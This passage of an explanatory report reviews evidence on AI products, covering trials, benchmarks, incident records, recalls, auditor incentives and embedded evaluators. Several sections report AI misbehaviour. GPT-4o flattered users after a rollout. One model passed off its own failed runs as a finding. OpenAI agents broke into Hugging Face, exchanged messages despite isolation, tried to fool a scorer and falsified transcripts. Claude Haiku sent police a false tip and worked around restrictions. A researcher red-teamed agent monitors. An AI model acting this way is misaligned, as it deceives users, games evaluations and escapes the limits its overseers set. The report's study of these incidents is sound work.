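| METR, second trial | 57 open-source developers | Jobs they agreed to submit | Time to finish | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new); neither significant |
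| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 employees of three companies | Ordinary work | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | Ordinary work | Pull requests | About 46% more by April 2026 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub users | Mostly public projects | Commits | 180% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same users | The same projects | Releases | 30% more |

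The tools improved greatly between the first row and the last, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one choice. The last two rows come closest to doing so, because they differ only in the outcome measured. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 180 per cent figure, but a company that sells software cares more about the 30 per cent figure. Who ran the study does not fully explain the differences in results either, since Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, co-authored the Copilot trial, the three company trials and the GitHub study.

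### A chatbot's score and its users' score

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) tested models alone and people using them on the same medical cases. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK short scenarios written by doctors, including one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

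When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

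In a study by Bean and colleagues, users did not get the full benefit of the chatbots' medical knowledge. They left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot offered several possibilities, they often failed to pick the right one. Two people described much the same signs of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers also tried using a language model as the patient, which would be a far cheaper test, but the results did not predict how real people would fare.

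The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or go to a doctor whatever the model said. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024. A newer model that asks good questions before answering could narrow the gap, but a higher score on written cases would not show that it had.

### A screening tool that did well

The MASAI trial of AI in breast-cancer screening shows how much a good trial can establish in a product's favour. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports its full results. Researchers led from Lund University ran the trial within Sweden's public screening programme. Its funders were the Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government, and did not include ScreenPoint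 Medical, which makes the software.

About 106,000 women took part. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, the software first rated each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested both the software and a new way of dividing the work. Interim results had shown that this arrangement cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

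Radiologists using the software found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent in the control group, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. Screening aims to prevent these interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a rate 12 per cent lower. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers showed, as they had intended, that the rate was no more than 20 per cent higher with far less reading by radiologists.

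The detection figure looks stronger than the interval-cancer figure partly because of how it is calculated. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years is too short to tell these apart or to measure deaths. Still, the evidence is better than for almost any other AI product, and a hospital can conclude from it that this software, used as it was in the trial, saves radiologists' time without an increase in missed cancers large enough for the trial to detect.

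### Benchmarks against real work

Most AI products never get a trial, so some researchers try to make tests more like real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and combines many benchmarks in an index, began in 2026 to also give models tasks from its own office. The October round had 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research report (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt, no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get.

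*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models scored when graders held their work to the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100 per cent means that it would be fine to hand the task over to the model. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent, which the paper counts as a failure because a manager would have sent every piece back. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

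In November, Hong (2026) tested the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, so a buyer choosing by the index would have thought them interchangeable. On the work tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

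The gap could be partly luck. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 9. A lead of 17 points would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain. The gap also depends on whose work the tasks come from. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

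Epoch's average may also understate how useful the models are. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the test leaves out work that Epoch has already partly automated. The models also worked without help, so it would take a trial to find out whether an employee would save time by correcting a model's draft instead of starting afresh.

### Slow trials and willing sites

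In the benefits office example, the tool raised the share of wrong letters from 1 to 1.25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a trial would need about 28,000 letters in each group. At 4,000 letters a month, the trial would take 14 months, and somebody would have to check every letter. Trials to detect rarer and more serious harms would take even longer, so regulators also rely on incident records.

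The vendor is likely to change the product before a study's results are published. METR published its finding of a slowdown in July 2025, and by the following February it thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier. The Oxford trial, published in a journal in 2026, tested models from 2024. The measured effects in such studies soon go out of date. A weakness in how people use the product, such as leaving out symptoms, may last longer, because a new model does not change users' habits.

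Organizations that agree to a study also differ from those that don't. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for AI tools without limits on use, and its managers wanted the project to succeed, so the researchers treat their estimate as nearer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Their records show that spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. A city with a fixed budget, old software and caseworkers who never asked for the tool is unlikely to see the same gain.

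## Records from systems in use: monitoring, recalls and incidents

Trials of AI products are slow and rare, but products in use constantly produce records, including user ratings, logs, recalls and incident reports. On 24 April 2025, for example, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release and how it weighed it.

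### The update that users liked

Most of OpenAI's evidence favoured release. The model did well on offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and product use. These users seemed to like it. Safety tests could have stopped the launch, but they covered mostly misuse by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

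The evidence against release came from experienced staff, who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between this vague unease and several sets of good numbers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that "the wrong call".

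The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared. In training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the A/B test measured the same user approval that the model had partly been trained to win, a model that had learned to please people would pass whether or not its advice was good.

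OpenAI described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. Its account of the decision is easier to believe, since a company has little reason to invent a story in which it wrongly overruled its own experts. The case documents market metrics outweighing expert judgement, but one case cannot show how often the experts are right. If testers felt uneasy about half of all updates and most of those updates proved harmless, a company that always deferred to them would hold back many good releases.

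Monitoring caught the fault quickly. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday usage data and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Gushing praise is easy to notice, however. If a user had slowly come to depend on the chatbot for advice about a marriage, two days of ratings would probably have missed the problem because the user would have seemed satisfied.

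OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems such as deception block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Businesses and researchers who wanted to compare the two versions therefore had no warning.

### Early recalls of medical devices

OpenAI decided for itself how much to publish about its withdrawal, but the FDA keeps a public database of medical device recalls, so outsiders can count them. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to that database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled. Some had been recalled more than once, so there were 182 recall events in total, 109 of them due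 to errors in diagnosis or measurement.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues put this at about double the rate for all devices that took the same route to market. Part of the difference may be because many AI devices are new, and one cleared in early 2024 could not yet have had a recall in its second year. But recalls are still concentrated early when the calculation allows for how long each device had been on sale. On that basis, 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1 per cent over the next two years, and 1.7 per cent over the two after that.

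Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Those that were recalled averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for recalled devices that makers had tested on old patient data or in a prospective trial. Recalls were more strongly linked to company ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead companies to rush launches, and call for further study.

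These associations have other possible explanations. The simplest is that a product with more units in use has more chances to show a fault. Suppose two scanners have the same fault, which appears once in 10,000 scans. A large company has sold its scanner to 500 hospitals that each do 1,000 scans a year, so the fault appears 50 times a year and somebody reports it. A small company has sold its scanner to five such hospitals, where the fault appears about once every two years and may be put down to chance. Only the large company recalls its scanner, although both have the same fault. Lee and colleagues adjusted for validation, ownership, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for the number of units in use.

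Hardware is another possible explanation. In Ren and colleagues' study of 903 devices, makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of software-only products. A maker may recall a scanner because of a loose part, which no test of its AI would have found. If listed companies make more scanners, or if scanner makers are less likely to report a clinical study of their AI, hardware could explain part of both associations. In Lee and colleagues' data, 27 of the 182 recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards.

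The follow-up by Ren and colleagues also found a weaker link between validation and recalls. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices with no clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After adjustment for hardware and many other features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. The statistical method shrinks uncertain effects towards zero, so it may understate the difference. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but the size of the benefit remains very unclear.

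A buyer can learn more from the reasons for the recalls. The problem Ren and colleagues most often linked to recalled devices was that people had not used the software as its maker expected. A maker can miss this problem even after testing its algorithm thoroughly on stored scans, because those tests don't involve people using the software.

### Six days at OpenAI

No public database records the failures of general-purpose models in comparable detail. Developers hold the fullest records, and outsiders usually see them only by invitation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks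 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. Earlier reports had suggested one or two, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes. The 700 belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

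The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that most seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A flaw in the test, ExploitGym, had encouraged this. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

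The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. As Charnock and colleagues point out, they could not question the main model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They worked mainly from records that OpenAI collected for them. The first batch had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then took 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Few investigations based on a company's records can estimate how much is missing.

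Agents had falsified passages in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but could not rule it out.

Many transcripts were also too long for people to read, running to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so METR had AI analysts do most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR expects that other errors remain. The number of messages, which came from searching and sorting files, is therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

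The largest gap was in the questions the team was allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, lists other exclusions in a summary with the same title as the report. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It could describe what the agents did but not judge why OpenAI had failed to stop them. To learn why, the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

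OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. Readers would not have known about this pressure if METR had not disclosed it, and a vendor's own report on an incident is likely to be subject to much stronger pressure.

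### A false tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, giving made-up information about a real killing. In the test, the model had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

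A complete log is of little use to the people affected by an incident if nobody searches it for months. The tip was in Anthropic's test logs from the start, and also in the police's tip records, where it was marked as spam. The spam filter was the only reason no detective had acted on it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic came across the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the event. The police heard about it nine days later, on the Wednesday before Anthropic published its review, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

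The tip was one of several unintended actions in the review, which Anthropic published on 9 October. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped. Others involved data that the owners offered only for a fee and weaknesses in outside servers. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and said it was changing its training.

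Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This strong response implies that the company did not yet trust its monitoring to do so. Anthropic carried out the review itself, searching its own logs, deciding what counted as an unintended action and choosing how much detail to give. The police could confirm the tip because they had their own copy, but the owner of a small website might have no record to check the company's account against.

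### What there is to monitor

Weak monitoring is common, according to a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which drew on input from experts in government, industry and universities. According to Gasser and colleagues' summary of the report, tests before release have become steadily more sophisticated, while monitoring after release remains underdeveloped and gets much less money and attention. The field has few validated methods or agreed good practices, and lacks a common vocabulary. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many companies monitor their products badly.

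NIST divides monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to the benefits office, with a record that might serve for each.

| Category | A record for the benefits tool | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of drafts with a wrong sum or date | City, after checking a sample |
| Operations | Hours when the tool is slow or unavailable | Vendor |
| Human factors | Share of drafts that caseworkers send unread | Vendor, in the tool's usage logs |
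| Security | Attempts to obtain another claimant's details | Vendor |
| Compliance | Share of refusals that explain the right of appeal | City |
| Large-scale impacts | Number of claimants who fall behind on their rent | Landlords, courts and charities |

The vendor could monitor half of these categories well from its own servers and still not know whether claimants were losing their homes. The record of arrears would also be the hardest to interpret, because rents and wages affect arrears too. Gasser and colleagues value the six categories because together they avoid reducing everything to a single score. They also warn that monitoring, like a benchmark, can become less reliable once people know which figures matter. If the city renewed the contract only when appeals stayed low, the vendor would gain from any change that made claimants less likely to appeal, including letters that sounded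 more final.

### Counting incidents without counting use

A record of incidents can mislead even if every entry is accurate, because many incidents are never entered. Ren and colleagues searched for their 903 devices in the FDA's database of adverse events and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Of the 43 devices that makers had recalled, 22 appeared in neither. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some entries. Still, a hospital that found nothing in either source could not conclude that a device had no problems.

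The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to make one. Of the benefits office's 50 wrong letters a month, about five, or one in ten, lead to appeals. Suppose the vendor cuts the wrong letters to 40 a month, and the city starts printing an appeal form on the back of each letter, so that one in four wrong letters leads to an appeal. The office now gets ten appeals a month, and the tool looks twice as bad in the record, although it makes fewer mistakes and more people are getting their money.

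Driverless cars have some of the most detailed public incident records of any AI product. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what readers can infer from them. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. The reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, several may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also omit how far the cars have driven. A company that reports 40 crashes looks worse than one that reports ten, but if the first has driven 10 million miles and the second 1 million, the first has four crashes per million miles and the second has ten.

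An incident rate is useful only if its denominator counts cases where the event could have happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on another Anthropic review, which looked for tests where a model had reached the open internet by mistake. The review found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, after a set-up error left models connected to the internet. To estimate how a model behaves when wrongly connected, one would have to divide by the number of wrongly connected runs rather than all transcripts, and that number could be very small.

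California's records on driverless cars show how people can use a figure for a purpose it wasn't collected for. Companies testing the cars on the state's roads had to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time a car's automated system stopped driving. Lin and colleagues object to ranking the companies by disengagements per mile, because the companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and the reports left out simulations, private roads and driving in other states. A company that sent its cars into difficult traffic to find their weaknesses would rank below one that kept to quiet suburbs. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

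The same mistake is possible with any compliance record. The benefits office may be able to prove that a caseworker approved every letter, because the law or the contract requires it. An auditor would need that fact, but could not conclude from it that the caseworkers read the letters, let alone that the sums in them were right.

Operators also influence the evidence by deciding what to log and how to define an event. A company whose cars record every scrape will report more crashes than one whose cars record only serious impacts. Lin and colleagues still see some value in operators' own analyses, such as Waymo's comparison of its crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in ordinary cars. Waymo could do this because it knew its own mileage, which the public crash database lacks. It also had an obvious interest in the result, so Lin and colleagues want such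 companies to explain their methods openly and independent researchers to repeat the work where they can.

Even good mileage data take a long time to show how often the worst outcomes happen. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous driverless fleet would have a 93 per cent chance of driving 7.14 million miles without one. A clean record over that distance is therefore almost no evidence about the fleet's risk of fatal crashes. Even with no fatal crashes, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than human drivers. By then the record would probably cover many versions of the software.

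## Evidence on auditors and advisers: who chooses, pays and publishes

A buyer who distrusts a vendor's tests and records can ask for an outside audit. But in most industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems risks losing a client. The best evidence on how much this affects audits, and whether new rules can fix it, comes from factories in western India.

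### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditors. The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

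Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards achieved little. Regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but three visits to a typical textile plant, with sampling and laboratory analysis, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

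The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment on all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, they made several changes at once. They assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

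Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the check. For smoke particles, the auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, a range where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. They found 59 per cent of plants over the limit, compared with the 7 per cent the auditors had reported. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits claimed, probably because inventing a narrow pass cost an auditor less than measuring a good result.

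The estimates for all pollutants together give the following picture.

| | Within the limit, according to engineers | Within the limit, according to auditors | Share of violations missing from audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | About two-thirds |
| Reformed system | 62% | 67% | About one-seventh |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest auditors.

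About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty.

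The experiment cannot show which change reduced false reports, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even if some readings were repeated. Higher pay alone would not stop an auditor from taking bribes as well. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped independently, but it does not come from a randomised comparison. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors could not count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

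The reform also did not make plants more likely to submit audits. In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or considered themselves exempt, and others preferred to risk a penalty.

### What carries over to AI

The benefits office could copy much of this. It could draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, pay a fixed fee out of its own budget, and have a second team re-mark one in five of the audited letters. A letter either gives the right rent and appeal deadline or it doesn't, so two competent markers should nearly always agree. If the auditor passed many letters that the second team failed, the city would know something was wrong with the audit.

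Other questions about AI cannot be answered with a measurement that a second team can repeat. Two experts may study a company's system for monitoring its AI agents and honestly disagree about whether it is adequate. Paying them for agreement would reward each for guessing the other's opinion and penalise an evaluator who found a danger that nobody else had thought of. The product may also change before the audit is repeated. Gujarat's engineers could measure smoke from the same boiler ten days later, but an AI vendor may have replaced the model by then.

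Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Far fewer organisations can examine the internal systems of a leading AI company, and choosing one of three at random would make little difference if all three depended on that company's goodwill. The central fund also raises the question of who should pay into it, which proposals for pooled funding address.

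Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The failure of the old system seems most likely to carry over, since the same arrangement is common elsewhere. Licences, limits on repeat work and the threat of disqualification did not keep audits honest when the plant chose the auditor and hardly anybody checked the readings.

### Shopping for a favourable evaluator

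A company that can choose its evaluator can mislead buyers even if every evaluator is honest. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security needed a good rating to sell it widely. It could show the security to several rating agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and pay only for the one it chose to use.

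Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model how issuers shop for ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. Each agency gives an honest estimate, which contains some error, and the issuer publishes the most favorable one. Investors take the published rating at face value. The more complex the asset, the more the honest estimates differ, and the more the issuer gains by shopping around.

A vendor that hires three laboratories can publish only the best result, which inflates the score in the same way as testing many variants and advertising the winner. If the laboratories are honest and the product's true score is 70, the best of the three results will average 71.7 when their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, but 75.1 when the product is harder to evaluate and the standard deviation is 6. Results for AI products can vary a great deal because evaluators use different questions and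 definitions of success.

Competition among evaluators can make inflated ratings more likely. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) shows that a second agency lets an issuer take its business elsewhere, so an agency may inflate its ratings to keep the client. This is especially so in a boom, when investors are more trusting and an inflated rating is less likely to damage the agency's reputation.

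Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies suggesting that business interests, and not only honest errors, affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex mortgage-related securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Neither study assigned payment at random, but honest errors alone would not produce differences that matched the agencies' business interests.

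Under a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies, issuers had to pay up front for their ratings. An agency could then earn a fee even if the issuer disliked its opinion. But the issuer still decided which agencies to approach next time, just as an AI vendor that pays its laboratory in advance can still choose a different one for the next evaluation.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

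Many auditors who favour a client may sincerely believe their reports. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that conflicts of interest work mainly through unconscious bias. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. An auditor who has worked with a client for years accepts one doubtful figure, then judges the next one against it, without ever feeling that they have decided to deceive anyone.

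*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports an experiment in which 139 professional auditors read five short cases and judged whether the accounts met accepted standards. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them. The rest imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts, even though the client and fee were imaginary. A real audit takes longer and exposes the auditor to legal liability, which may make people more careful, but it also involves real money and relationships.

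Bribery and unconscious bias call for different remedies. Penalties for false reports deter people who know their reports are false, but have much less effect on an evaluator who sincerely thinks a model's answers were good enough. Bazerman and colleagues wanted auditors to have fixed contracts that clients could not end early, and wanted to bar auditors from selling consulting services to clients or taking jobs with them. These rules reduce the auditor's interest in a favourable result rather than relying on the auditor to resist it.

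The Gujarat experiment does not settle how well such rules work against unconscious bias, because the auditors there had often made up their readings. An auditor who knowingly invents a number can easily stop. An evaluator judging whether a chatbot's advice was reasonable can much more easily be biased without realising it, and re-marking by a second evaluator with the same client would not reveal that bias.

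### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require audits of AI products in ordinary commercial use. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to obtain a bias audit each year, post a summary of it and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

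The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low one. The audit also does not test whether the people selected are good at the job, so a tool that chose at random would score well.

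Few employers have published these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The low figure does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that posts no audit may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an applicant cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to read the law narrowly, because a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

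The city did little to find out which explanation was right. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city department waited for complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

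The review included a check similar to Gujarat's repeat readings. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These are only potential cases, since the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But employers have little reason to publish an unflattering audit, or even to commission one, when the regulator finds one problem where a second reviewer finds 17.

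### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most advanced AI companies have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested these companies' models through a programming interface, which let them see how a model answers but little of how the company uses and controls it. In March 2026 METR reported on the first trial of the new approach, in which one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

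Rein found several vulnerabilities that were new to Anthropic. According to *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, some have since been fixed, and none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic received all 26 pages of Rein's findings, while some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. This was useful security work, but even inside METR few people could check the conclusions against the full findings.

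A second engagement followed at OpenAI that summer, when METR and Redwood Research examined the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues consider both engagements valuable but limited, because each was short, involved few people and covered a narrow range of activity.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement with METR, soon after the company had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.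 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

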